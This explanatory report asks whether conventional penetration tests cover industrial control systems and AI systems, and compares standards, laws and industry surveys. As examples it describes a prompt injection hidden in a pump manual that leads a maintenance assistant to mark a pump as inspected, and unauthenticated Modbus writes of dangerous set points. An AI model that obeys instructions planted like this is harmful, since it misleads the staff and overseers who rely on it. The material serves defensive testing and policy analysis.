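# Do conventional penetration tests cover AI systems and operational technology?

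## What a penetration test is, and what makes OT and AI systems different

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attack on agreed systems, meant to show which weaknesses an attacker could exploit and with what effect. The usual targets are office networks, internet-facing services and web applications. A conventional programme repeats tests on those targets, usually every year.

Many organisations also run operational technology (OT) and AI systems. OT means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as in power stations, waterworks and factories. An AI system is a deployed system in which a learned model (software whose behaviour comes from data instead of rules written by a programmer) materially affects what the system does. Whether a conventional penetration testing programme covers either one depends on how the tests work and what these systems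 consist of.

### The stages of a test

The best-known description of a penetration test is in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as SP 800-115. The guide divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Other descriptions divide much the same work into more stages. *Critical Infrastructure Security* (Orleans-Bosomtwe, 2024) lists seven in the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, and *ICSSPulse* (Takaronis, Kollarou and colleagues, 2026) lists six.

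During planning, before anyone touches a system, the client and the testers settle the rules, record management's approval and set goals. The scope is the written list of which systems, methods and times are allowed in the test and which are not. The rules of engagement state which actions the testers may take, when they must stop, whom to contact and how to handle data.

During discovery, the testers first collect machine names, network addresses and employees' contact details, then scan the network to see which machines respond and what services they run. Programs often send their version number to anyone who connects. The testers then compare their findings with databases of known flaws and with their own experience. Scanning software makes this comparison automatically. A person is much slower, but can find new or obscure flaws that the software misses.

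In the attack stage, the testers try to exploit the weaknesses they suspect. For example, a web form might pass whatever a user types straight into a database query. A tester types database commands where the form expects a name, and if the database runs them, the tester has confirmed a SQL injection flaw. One successful exploit often doesn't give full control. It may only reveal more about the network or slightly raise the tester's privileges, and the testers then return to discovery from their new position. Scarfone and colleagues draw this as a loop between attack and discovery. The loop is much of what a client pays for, since most tests look for combinations of weaknesses that together give more access than any single one would. The testers can agree to stop before a step that would cause damage, once they have shown that the damage is possible.

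Testers keep logs and write interim reports throughout the test, then write a final report that describes the weaknesses, rates the risk and recommends fixes.

Scarfone and colleagues also list the kinds of flaw that testers mostly exploit, including insecure settings, defects in the core of the operating system, programs that fail to check their input, and wrong file permissions. The baseline skills they ask of a tester match these flaws: extensive knowledge of networking and operating systems, advanced knowledge of vulnerabilities and exploits, and techniques for evading detection. These flaws and skills still describe testing an office network well enough, but they have little to do with the chemistry of water treatment or the behaviour of a language model.

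Four other exercises are easy to confuse with a penetration test. In a vulnerability scan, software reports flaws that may exist, with many false alarms, and nobody tries to exploit them. A red-team exercise is a covert attack that senior management has approved and the IT staff do not know about, so it tests the defenders' reactions as well as the defences. Scarfone and colleagues, who call this covert testing, point out that the testers do not try to find every weakness and normally get in through the most basic ones. A threat-led penetration test uses intelligence about named attackers to imitate how they would attack an organisation's critical functions, and is used mainly in financial regulation. AI red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI system's behaviour, often for harmful output as well as security failures, and may not involve breaking into a network.

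### A small control network

Imagine a waterworks that has to keep a tank filled to a certain height. A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment according to a stored program. The PLC compares the reading with a target value, the set point, and starts or stops a pump. The level changes, the sensor measures it again, and so on. Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023), in *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, another NIST publication, call this a control loop and give cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. (With NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026), the institute began revising the guide in January 2026.)

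An operator watches the tank on a screen, the human-machine interface, and can change the set point there. An engineer programs the PLC from an engineering workstation. A server called a data historian stores the measurements. Eventually someone in the office wants them for planning or maintenance, and the plant is linked to the office network. Such links, whether to office networks, remote access or cloud services, are called IT/OT convergence.

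The Purdue model is the usual way to map operational technology, with levels that run from the physical process up to the business. SANS, a security training organisation, traces the model to Purdue University in the early 1990s. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes it as still widely accepted.

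| Purdue level | What sits there | In the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Level sensor, pump |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLC |
| 2 | Local supervision | Operator screen |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Data historian |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Office computers, planning software |

Stouffer and colleagues recommend a buffer zone, or DMZ, between the plant and the business levels. Traffic from the office ends at a server in the zone, and firewalls permit connections only between adjacent levels, so a computer at level 4 cannot reach a PLC directly. A stricter alternative is a one-way gateway, which lets measurements out and nothing back in. Actual plants have connections that bypass these controls. Many remote sites, for instance, have their own dial-up or wide-area connection so that staff can diagnose and repair equipment from a distance.

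### Why safety and availability come first

Office security programmes typically rank confidentiality first, then integrity (nobody has altered the data), then availability (the system is running when someone needs it). For OT, Stouffer and colleagues put safety first and confidentiality last, though they place availability before integrity in one passage and after it in another. Safety matters most and confidentiality least because a program running in a PLC acts directly on the physical world. A pump that runs when it should not can flood a building or spoil a supply, whereas a leaked tank reading does little harm.

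Availability ranks high because many industrial processes run continuously. Rebooting a machine, a routine fix in an office, is often unacceptable in a plant, where staff must plan outages days or weeks ahead. Office applications can also tolerate some delay, but a controller that receives a reading late may act on outdated information.

OT components last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office components, according to Stouffer and colleagues, and some OT systems last more than 20. Older devices may lack encryption, error logging or even password protection, and may not have the spare memory or computing power to add them. Some run operating systems that suppliers no longer patch. If a tester finds a known flaw in such a device, the owner may be unable to fix it and may only be able to isolate the device.

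These differences affect how a test is done as well as what it finds. Scarfone and colleagues warn that whenever a tester interacts directly with a system, it may halt unexpectedly, and on a plant network even a scan can disturb a controller. Takaronis and colleagues add that common tools such as Nmap, a network scanner, and Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks, are not fully equipped to handle the timing and meaning of industrial protocols. In response, they present a platform for practising attacks on simulated equipment, which illustrates what an attack at this level looks like.

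Modbus, a widely used industrial protocol, presents a device's data as numbered cells. Coils hold a single bit and holding registers hold a 16-bit value, and others on the network can read or write both. In a waterworks, a coil might switch a pump and a register might hold a set point. If the device does not check who sent a request, an attacker who can reach it can use a correctly formed message containing a dangerous value, without a conventional exploit. A tester can show that the write succeeded, but needs an engineer who knows the process to judge whether it would overflow a tank, because that depends on pipes, valves and alarms.

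### The parts of an AI system

Suppose the same waterworks gives its maintenance staff an assistant that answers questions in plain language. The assistant is built around a large language model, which takes in text and generates text in response. The model's behaviour comes from its training data, the many examples it learned from. Somebody who can tamper with those examples can change the model's behaviour, and an inspector will not find the change by reading program code.

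The prompt is the text that goes into the model. It contains the staff member's question and standing instructions from whoever runs the assistant, which the staff member normally doesn't see. The system may also search a collection of manuals and past work orders and paste relevant passages, called retrieved documents, into the prompt. Tools are functions that the model can call, for example to query the historian or open a work order. A system that uses tools to take actions on its own initiative is usually called an AI agent. The interface is the chat window with its login and the web services behind it. The human user reads the answer and acts on it. CISA counts the user among the risks, since operators who rely too heavily on an AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed.

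A conventional web application test suits some of these parts very well. The tester can try the login, check whether one employee can access another's records, and attack the servers. CISA states that traditional security risks remain in AI systems and that access control, auditing and encryption still apply, so a product with a model in it still needs the conventional test.

The usual definition of a penetration test fits prompt injection badly. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where a language model will read it, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. For example, a contractor could upload a pump manual with a line on page 40 that tells the assistant to record the pump as inspected. When an employee later asks about that pump, the system retrieves the page, and the model may follow that instruction. The attacker has not stolen a password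 or crashed a program. Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but a programmer can keep database commands separate from user-supplied data, whereas a language model receives both instructions and documents as text. Whether such an attack counts as penetration depends on how one redefines the word for AI.

Randomness also makes language models harder to test. Developers usually build some in, CISA notes, so the same input does not always produce the same response. Suppose an injected instruction works on 2% of attempts, independently each time. A tester who tries it once has a 98% chance of seeing it fail. The chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.98 to the power 50, or about 36%. The tester would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A patient attacker will easily make that many attempts, and a system that handles thousands of requests a day will easily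 process that many.

Some AI systems work with measurements rather than language. CISA places predictive models, which learn from measurements to forecast faults or flag odd readings, mainly at Purdue levels 0 to 3. It places language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. A predictive model in the waterworks would take sensor readings as its input and have no chat window or retrieved documents. It can fail by raising no alert about a failing pump.

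### Four questions for judging coverage

Coverage is the share of the ways to cause a serious loss that a programme has examined by a method able to reveal them. Nobody can calculate that share exactly, because nobody has a complete list of the ways. It is still possible to take one route to a loss at a time, such as a false set point in the PLC or a poisoned manual in the assistant's collection, and ask four things about it:

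1. Is the system in scope?
2. Can the method be used on it?
3. Would the test recognise a failure?
4. Is the result still current?

A "no" to any of them takes the route out of coverage, however good the other answers are.

Scope is the easiest to check because it is written down. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge that limited resources, especially time, often make testing narrow, while an attacker can take as long as necessary. In an external test, the client typically gives the testers little more than a list of network addresses. If the plant network is not on the list, or a supplier hosts the AI model elsewhere, the testers will not find that system unless a path happens to lead to it.

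A system can be in scope for a penetration test without being attacked. If the rules of engagement reasonably forbid any active traffic to a PLC because it is running a pump, the testers never carry out the attack stage on it. Scarfone and colleagues suggest using a similarly configured copy for tests that might interrupt service, but the results apply to the original only to the extent that the two match.

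A tester can easily recognise a failure such as a compromised administrator's account or a stolen file. Recognising one on a controller takes knowledge of the process it controls, as the Modbus example shows. For an AI model, someone must decide before the test which outputs count as failures. A wrong maintenance interval looks just like a right one, so a tester with no standard to compare it against will miss it.

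Scarfone and colleagues call an assessment a snapshot of security at a given point in time. A finding about an OT controller may hold for years because controllers change slowly, though a new remote connection can quickly undo the reasoning around it. Findings about AI systems go out of date faster. CISA describes model drift, in which a model grows less accurate as it meets data unlike its training data, and a change in the production process can be enough to cause it. The assistant's behaviour may also change when its supplier replaces the model or when somebody adds a document to the collection. Scarfone and colleagues thought that a yearly penetration test "may be sufficient", but they based this on the test's high cost and potential impact, not on how long its results stay valid.

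## What laws and standards require a test to include

Laws and standards often determine much of a test's scope before the client and the testers first meet. A company that takes card payments must test the systems that handle card data. A large bank in the European Union must test functions that the financial system depends on. Very few rules mention pump controllers or language models.

A common explanation for poor coverage is that security budgets are limited and managers first pay for the tests that auditors check, so a system that no rule mentions may never be tested. This is plausible, but people tend to assume it without checking. If it is wrong, a new rule might add paperwork without finding many more flaws.

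### Do organisations test only what they have to?

The payment card industry shows how this could happen. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) applies to merchants and other organisations that handle card data. It lists the steps an assessor should take to check each requirement. For a penetration test, the assessor examines the scope of work and the latest results, and interviews staff to confirm that the tester was qualified and independent. Suppose the waterworks takes card payments. An assessor who follows these steps there has no reason to ask when anyone last tested the PLC, so a manager who can afford only one test this year has a reason to choose the one the assessor will check.

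PCI DSS also lets an organisation reduce the scope through segmentation, which uses firewalls and similar barriers to isolate the card systems from other networks. Systems outside those barriers can then be excluded. Segmentation helps protect card data because fewer machines can reach it, but the yearly test may then cover only a small part of the organisation.

The incentive exists, but that does not show how organisations respond to it. The European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022) is Article 26 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs how financial firms withstand computer failures and attacks. In a recital, a passage in the preamble that gives reasons for the law, EU lawmakers wrote that vulnerabilities remain undetected where testing is not required, and that other parts of the financial sector were unlikely to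 adopt testing on a meaningful scale without a law. The recital gives no figures for either claim and was written to justify the rule, so it is evidence of little more than what lawmakers believed.

However, some organisations evidently paid for AI testing that neither the EU nor PCI DSS required. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit*, an article by a security testing firm, cites HackerOne figures on bug bounties, in which organisations pay outsiders who report flaws. Valid reports of prompt injection grew by 540% in 2025, and valid reports of AI vulnerabilities overall by 210%. The EU's security requirements for high-risk AI did not apply that year, and the penetration testing requirement in PCI DSS does not mention prompt injection. The figures come without starting numbers, so the growth may be from a handful of reports, and companies that run bug bounties are probably keener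 on testing than most.

NVISO also cites an IBM finding that 97% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Access control is a very common requirement in security standards, but the finding does not show whether such general requirements help protect systems that the standards do not name. It covers only organisations that had a breach, and it does not separate out those that were subject to such a requirement.

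Better evidence would compare similar organisations with and without a rule, or the same organisations before and after one took effect. Under DORA, authorities order some firms to run threat-led tests and not others, but they choose firms whose failure would do the most damage. Those firms probably test more anyway, so comparing the two groups could overstate the rule's effect. Nobody yet knows how many systems go untested because of what the rules leave out. It is safer to claim only that a rule backed by an assessor makes the test it requires hard to cancel, and does not protect other tests.

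### The main texts compared

Security rules mix requirements with advice, and the two are easy to confuse. PCI DSS prints its requirements in one column and its guidance in another. In an EU law, the articles are binding and the recitals help to interpret them. Stouffer and colleagues wrote their OT guide for US federal agencies, but anyone else may use it voluntarily. Its Appendix F adapts NIST's general security controls to OT, including CA-8 (penetration testing). The main legal text on AI security is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces with a short summary.

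| Text | Who is bound | What it covers | How often | On live systems? | OT or model behaviour mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, requirement 11.4 | Organisations that handle card data | Card systems, their perimeter and the barriers around them | Every 12 months and after significant changes; barriers every 6 months for service providers | Not stated | Neither |
| DORA, Article 26 | Financial firms that an authority selects | Several or all critical or important functions | Every 3 years, unless the authority changes this | Yes | Neither |
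| NIST OT overlay, CA-8 | US federal agencies; voluntary for others | High-impact OT | Left to the organisation | Allowed, with care | OT only |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Accuracy, robustness and security; no penetration test specified | No interval | Not stated | Model behaviour only |

### Payment cards

Requirement 11.4 almost fully specifies a conventional programme. The organisation must document a testing method that covers the whole perimeter of the card data environment and its critical systems. Testers must work from inside and outside the network and attack the applications, network and operating systems. The organisation must then correct the exploitable weaknesses and repeat the test to confirm the corrections. The tester can be an employee who is qualified and organisationally independent.

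The duty to test again after a significant change is the most useful part for AI. If the waterworks adds a language model to its payment site, a new test may be due at once. The content of that test is less certain. Application tests must at least look for the vulnerabilities listed elsewhere in the standard, and under the guidance, techniques should suit the environment. A tester could include prompt injection, but requirement 11.4 does not mention it, and an assessor could easily accept a test without it. The age of the requirements may partly explain this. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Just Published PCI DSS v4.0.1*, the 2024 revision neither added nor deleted any requirement, so the substance dates from March 2022, before chat assistants built on language models were common.

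The same test can also involve the plant network. An organisation that relies on segmentation must have testers confirm that the barriers isolate the card systems from all out-of-scope systems, including the plant network. The testers must therefore check whether somebody on the plant network can reach the card data, but they need not check whether somebody in the payment office can reach the PLC, which is what the plant manager would want to know. A board that hears "the segmentation test passed" could easily think both directions were safe. The PCI Security Standards Council itself warns that a penetration test has no pass or fail, and that a test that found nothing usually reflects badly on the tester. The guidance also suggests port scanning for the segmentation check, and scanning from the plant network may disturb equipment that the requirement does not mention.

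One clause in PCI DSS would be worth copying for AI. It requires a supplier that hosts many customers' systems on shared equipment either to give customers prompt access to test, or to show them enough evidence that somebody has tested their part to the same requirements. A waterworks that rents a language model for its maintenance staff would have to negotiate such a right, because the model has nothing to do with card data and PCI DSS therefore doesn't apply.

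### Large financial firms

Article 26 of DORA bases the scope of a threat-led test on a firm's functions. A bank must identify all the systems that support its critical or important functions, including those it has outsourced. It then decides which functions the test should cover, and the authority validates that decision. A machine-learning model that blocks fraudulent payments supports a critical function, so the bank must identify it too, although the article does not mention AI. The same is arguably true of the controls that cool the bank's data centre.

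Testers may not attack the fraud model even though it is on the list. More detailed rules from the European Union (2025) follow TIBER-EU, an older European framework for threat-led tests. Testers who imitate a gang known for stealing through payment systems will attack the model if the gang would, but they don't need to if they can get the money by stealing an administrator's password. The scenario may also leave out attacks that no known group has used yet, which is a drawback for testing AI because attacks on it are so new.

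DORA requires these tests to run on live production systems, and the firm must control the risk of disruption. Live testing makes sense for a bank because a copy may lack the real settings and staff. The same rule would be reckless for many industrial plants, where a mistake can do physical damage.

The law also requires banks that the EU classes as significant to use external testers for every test, according to *DORA*, a page by Austria's financial regulator, the FMA. Other firms may use their own testers but must hire external ones for every third test. With one test every three years, such a firm might use an external tester once in nine years.

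### Industrial equipment and the independent tester

NIST's general catalogue of security controls has three baselines, or starting sets, for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. Stouffer and colleagues' adaptation of the catalogue for OT, called an overlay, selects penetration testing only for high-impact systems, as the general baselines do. The overlay selects vulnerability monitoring and scanning at all three levels, but a scan will not show whether an attacker could get from an operator's workstation to a pump.

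CA-8(1), an addition to the control, calls for an independent tester or team. NIST's general baseline includes it for high-impact systems, but the OT overlay removes it as a concession to industry. Stouffer and colleagues explain that testing OT effectively takes specific expertise, and that it may not be feasible to find independent people who have it. They still recommend an independent tester. The baseline for a high-impact federal OT system therefore includes a penetration test, but an independent tester is only recommended. For a city waterworks outside the federal government, both the test and the independent tester are only recommendations.

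There is a good case for the concession. An outsider who knows web applications but has never worked with a PLC could do real damage in a running plant, whereas the plant's own engineers know which register holds the set point and what happens if it changes. OT tests need unusual care, often on a copy or during a planned outage, and so need people who understand the equipment. A requirement that an owner cannot meet may also lead to no test at all, or to a test by somebody who is independent but not competent. If the choice is between a competent in-house test and an incompetent outside one, the in-house test is safer and more likely to find something.

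The first argument against in-house testing is that testers miss flaws because people tend to test a network with the same assumptions they used to build it. An engineer who believes a contractor removed the old dial-up line years ago will not look for it. Staff may also hesitate to report a serious flaw in a colleague's or manager's work. These problems matter more in a penetration test than in most checks, because the tester is supposed to do what the designers did not expect.

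Removing CA-8(1) for every high-impact OT system is also hard to justify. NIST's stated reason, that an independent team may not be feasible for *all* such systems, supports allowing exceptions, but the removal exempts even owners who never looked for a team. Elsewhere, the overlay lets owners use a compensating control, a substitute that gives comparable protection, when OT cannot support a requirement. NIST could have kept CA-8(1) in the baseline and let owners who looked for an independent team and found none record that and propose a substitute.

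The overlay is not entirely consistent on this point either. It still requires independent assessors for general security assessments of moderate- and high-impact OT. It says they should have experience with OT and understand the plant's health, safety and environmental risks. So NIST assumes there are enough independent people with industrial knowledge to assess many more systems than the high-impact ones. One defense of the removal is that an assessor can do much of the work by reading documents and checking settings, while a penetration tester must also know how to break in, and few people can do both. This is probably true, but the overlay gives no figures for the shortage.

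The supply problem is serious if "independent" means an outside firm. PCI DSS requires only organisational independence, so a qualified employee can do the test. Under that definition, a utility with several plants could send engineers from one plant to test another. They would have the right knowledge and would not have built the network they were testing. Small utilities with one plant and two engineers would still struggle to find an independent tester.

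On balance, the case for independent testing is stronger, at least for larger owners. They can make independence the norm and ask for a written reason when a test isn't independent. DORA's rotation would also be a workable compromise for OT. The plant's own staff would do some tests and outsiders the rest, but outsiders would need to test more often than once in nine years.

### High-risk AI in the European Union

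Article 15 of the AI Act is the only text in the table that describes attacks on a model's behaviour. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection is not listed by name, but injecting a line into a pump manual is plainly an attempt to alter a system's outputs.

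The article requires an "appropriate" level of security throughout the system's life, but it does not specify a penetration test, an interval or a tester. NVISO concludes that security testing is "a legal expectation" for these systems. NVISO sells such tests and so has an interest in this reading, but the reading is reasonable. A provider could hardly show that a model resists attack if nobody had attacked it, and Article 9 of the same law separately requires providers to test high-risk systems as part of risk management. But providers have a lot of freedom in choosing the method. An evaluation against a fixed set of hostile inputs might satisfy a regulator and still be far weaker than a week of testing by a skilled person.

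These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. For systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which National Law Review notes includes critical infrastructure, the duties apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by certain EU product safety laws, listed in Annex I, they apply from 2 August 2028. Older guides, including NVISO's, still give August 2026. Lawmakers delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Those standards are meant to help providers comply, so until they exist a provider has little guidance on what an "appropriate" level is.

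Even after those dates, much of the AI in a plant may fall outside Article 15. In water supply, the high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component, a term the Omnibus narrowed. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The provider determines the intended purpose. According to a recital, systems meant solely for user assistance, performance optimisation or convenience do not have a safety function.

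The maintenance assistant at the waterworks looks like user assistance, so it probably falls outside the definition. A model that adjusts pump speeds to save electricity is harder to classify. Its purpose is optimisation, which the recital excludes, but if a bad output could overflow the tank, its failure might endanger people or property and so meet the second half of the definition. A provider who wants to avoid the high-risk rules has an incentive to stress the model's purpose and say little about the effects of its failure. A buyer should ask for the provider's reasoning on both.

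The Act also exempts high-risk systems that a provider lawfully put on the market before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly. The exemption extends to later units of the same type and model. Given how long plants keep their equipment, a predictive model that a supplier first sold in November 2027 could still be running unchanged in the 2040s without being subject to Article 15. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

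Under the Omnibus, Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The supplier of a robot with a learned vision system will therefore have its security duties set by that law.

### Grid operators, equipment makers and the UK's AI code

Operators of the North American power grid must follow CIP-010, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It covers OT directly but requires vulnerability assessments instead of penetration tests. In the version current in 2025, owners of high- and medium-impact control systems had to assess them at least every 15 months and could do so on paper. High-impact systems also needed an active assessment every 36 months where technically feasible, either in a test environment or, with precautions, on the live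 system. An owner could comply for years without anyone trying to exploit a flaw. NERC revises its standards often, so the current requirements may differ.

IEC 62443 is a family of international standards for industrial security, and it binds an organisation only when a contract or regulator requires it. Part 4-1, for makers of industrial control products, includes penetration testing during product development. This is useful to buyers because the maker can attack a PLC on a bench without putting a running plant at risk. But a bench test covers the PLC as shipped, not the set points, firewall rules and remote connections that the plant adds later.

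The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, is voluntary. ETSI, a European standards body, published a technical specification based on it later that year. The code calls for developers to test models and systems before release, and for the organisations that run them to test before deployment. It only recommends that the testers be independent and have skills relevant to AI. The code also advises developers to treat a major update as a new version and test it again. For a waterworks whose supplier may replace the model at any time, this is more useful than a yearly test, provided the supplier announces the update.

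## Drawing the scope so that AI and industrial systems are not left out

Where no law or standard names a system, the scope determines whether anyone tests it. Suppose a hypothetical water utility has 645 assets, made up of 600 office computers, 2 web applications, 40 PLCs, 1 data historian, 1 model that recommends pump settings to the operators and 1 chatbot for staff. A conventional test of the office computers and web applications covers 602 of them, and a security manager could in good faith report 93% coverage to the board.

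The figure is misleading because it gives a receptionist's laptop the same weight as a PLC that starts a pump. The 600 computers probably share a few standard set-ups, so testers who have attacked 20 of them will learn little from the other 580. The utility could buy 400 more laptops, include them in the test and report 96% without making its pumps any safer. It could also leave the plant and the AI tools off the asset list and report 100%. Coverage depends on which routes to a serious loss are tested, and counting machines doesn't reveal those routes.

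The conventional test gives the other 43 assets some protection, since an intruder may well reach the plant through an office computer. But it can't show what the intruder could then do to a pump, or whether the model would recommend a dangerous setting if somebody altered the historian's data.

### How plant equipment drops out

A client usually defines the scope by the number of systems and their network addresses. Scarfone and colleagues recommend including these details, listing the systems that testers may not touch, and getting signatures from everyone concerned. For web applications, the client adds the web addresses. Most of this information comes from the IT department's asset list. That works well for an office, because the IT department bought the computers, gave them their addresses and can switch them off.

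The IT department may not have chosen, run or recorded the PLCs, because plant engineers often do this themselves for control equipment. In a Palo Alto Networks survey that Pogorelec describes in *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (2026), 74% of respondents had not integrated their IT and OT security operations. The IT department can't just scan the plant to complete its list of equipment, since a scan can disturb a controller. Ordinary discovery tools also can't interpret industrial protocols well enough to identify what they find, according to Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025*, though Dragos sells tools for this purpose.

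A scope defined by address ranges can miss industrial equipment. Some older controllers communicate over a serial cable and have no network address. A remote pumping station may use a mobile modem whose address belongs to the phone company, outside the ranges that the utility knows as its own. Pogorelec reports in *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026) that attackers had hit water systems in at least seven US states by early August 2026, and that the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency said the attackers had reached PLCs exposed to the internet. A conventional external test could easily find an exposed PLC, but only if the scope included its address.

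An address range can also include a controller by accident. Forescout, a security company, found that only 13% of OT network segments were fully isolated and that OT devices often shared segments with other company equipment (Kovacs, 2026, *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*). A client may therefore give testers a range it believes contains only office machines, and the testers may scan a PLC without knowing it. This is worse than leaving the PLC out, because nobody has planned for the scan or warned the operators.

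Equipment under a supplier's warranty or support contract is often left out of scope for commercial reasons. The contract may forbid outsiders from altering the equipment or even connecting to it, and the owner may depend too heavily on the supplier to argue. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 58% of respondents to a 2026 SANS survey expected that losing their main automation supplier would halt their operations within a year. An owner this dependent will not risk the contract for a penetration test unless somebody senior insists.

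An organisation may also exclude a system that it considers too important for a particular type of test, such as the payroll database in Scarfone and colleagues' example. The same reasoning applies much more strongly to an industrial plant. Cobalt's *Red Team Rules of Engagement (RoE)*, a checklist from a testing firm, lists critical infrastructure and systems that manage life as typically out of scope. SecureLayer7, another testing firm, illustrates good rules with a hospital that allows attacks on its administrative networks and staff email but puts medical devices off limits.

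Penetration testers should not experiment on a live infusion pump, but a hospital could let them test a spare one on a bench, and a utility could do the same with a spare PLC. When the exclusion list gives only a device's name and address, the next person to write the scope copies the entry, and after a few years nobody remembers that the original objection was only to testing the device while it was live.

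### How AI systems drop out

The chatbot probably runs on a provider's servers, so a standard exclusion for third-party systems would exclude it from the test. If the pump model runs on the utility's own server, the testers may well attack the server without ever giving the model a false reading.

AI that arrives inside bought software is easier to miss. Suppose the staff chatbot began as a new button in a document-sharing product that the utility had used for years. The supplier switched it on in an update, so there was no purchase, no project and no new entry on the asset list. Even if the product is in scope, its AI feature may get little attention. *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), from PCI SSC, the council behind the payment card standard, advises that off-the-shelf web software usually needs only a test of the network and of the software's settings, not of the application itself,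 because the customer is not responsible for its source code.

This was reasonable advice for webmail in 2015, because a customer who finds a flaw in the supplier's code can't fix it. But with an AI feature, much of the danger comes from what the customer controls, such as which folders the chatbot can read, whose records it can search and what it can do without asking. The customer can use the same advice to bring these permissions back into scope, since under it the tester should still check that the software is configured securely. Someone has to recognise, though, that an AI feature's access to the maintenance folder is a security setting.

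Staff also use tools that nobody has approved. A planner who pastes work orders into a free chatbot has sent plant data to an outside company, and the IT department has no invoice, server or address to add to its list.

Testers are poorly placed to notice any of this. The University of South Carolina's *Penetration Testing Standard*, a working document whose wording closely follows the payment card guidance, makes the organisation under test responsible for defining the scope and asks it to supply a diagram of all the network segments in scope. A tester can't tell from that diagram what the client forgot. The standard also asks for a list of segments that the university has isolated from its card data. That list is more useful here, because a tester can ask what is in each segment.

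### What surveys show about unseen equipment

Several recent surveys asked organisations how much of their OT they could see. Companies that sell OT security products paid for or sponsored all of these surveys, and the survey questions differ more than the headlines suggest. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports the SANS survey for that year. Dragos was one of the sponsors, according to its *5 Critical Takeaways from the 2025 SANS State of OT Security*. Claroty was a sponsor of the 2026 edition, according to its *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights*.

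| Survey | Who answered | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANS, 2025 | 330 professionals | Full coverage by OT-specific detection | 20% at Purdue level 3, 10% at level 2 |
| SANS, 2026 | 696 practitioners | Full visibility of an attack's stages across IT and OT | 13% |
| Honeywell, 2026 | 603 security, risk and operations leaders | A complete asset inventory | 21% |
| Palo Alto Networks, 2026 | More than 1,600 security and operations leaders | Unable to see every connected OT asset | 68% |

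Honeywell's question matters most for scoping because a client needs a list of equipment to write a scope. A plant can have a complete list without monitoring anything on it. The true share with a complete inventory is probably below 21%, since people who say theirs is complete can't know about equipment they have missed.

Two reports of the same survey show how much wording matters. According to Pogorelec, 88% of respondents described their OT security programmes as "planned or design-led", but gHale (2026), in *Visibility Key to Reducing Security Risk*, reports that 88% called their programmes mature. An incomplete inventory would be unsurprising in an organisation in the first year of carrying out a carefully planned programme, but embarrassing in one that called itself mature.

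Fortinet, which also sells security products, has its own figures. Alcock (2026), a Fortinet manager, reports that only 14% of business leaders have full OT visibility, and Alger (2026) adds that 23% of respondents could see only half of their OT. Every one of these companies has something to sell to people who can't see their equipment, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. Still, no two of them used the same measure, and none found that even half of organisations had a full view, so incomplete equipment lists are clearly common.

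Visibility is only a precondition for testing, and there is much less evidence on testing itself. The best evidence comes from Christopher, who asked how far penetration testing covered each level of the Purdue model. The share of respondents with at least partial coverage was not much above 20% at any level. The survey called the activity "safety-minded penetration testing" and put red and purple team exercises in brackets after it, so some organisations that run an ordinary test of their plant network may have answered no. (In a purple team exercise, attackers and defenders work together.) But "partially covered" could mean one test at one site out of fifty. People who answer a SANS survey also probably take more interest in OT security than most, which would raise the figure.

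In the 2026 survey, a separate and smaller group of leaders answered a related question. Only 14% reported routine technical validation, and 43% called theirs ad hoc or missing major elements (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). Validation here included threat hunting, a search for intruders already inside, so the 14% is not a figure for penetration testing.

Remote connections may be the worst gap in the lists, and whoever writes the scope can hardly include connections they don't know about. In Christopher's survey, 31% of respondents had no formal central inventory of active remote access points to their OT, or no inventory at all. Half of the organisations that had suffered an incident reported unauthorised access from outside.

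### Is AI usually left out?

The testing firm Clone Systems writes in *Why Your Annual Penetration Test Isn’t Covering Your AI Systems* that when it asks clients what to include in the annual test, AI systems are "almost never on the list". It gives three reasons: the security staff don't know the AI is there, they assume the web application test covers it, or they think of it as the vendor's responsibility.

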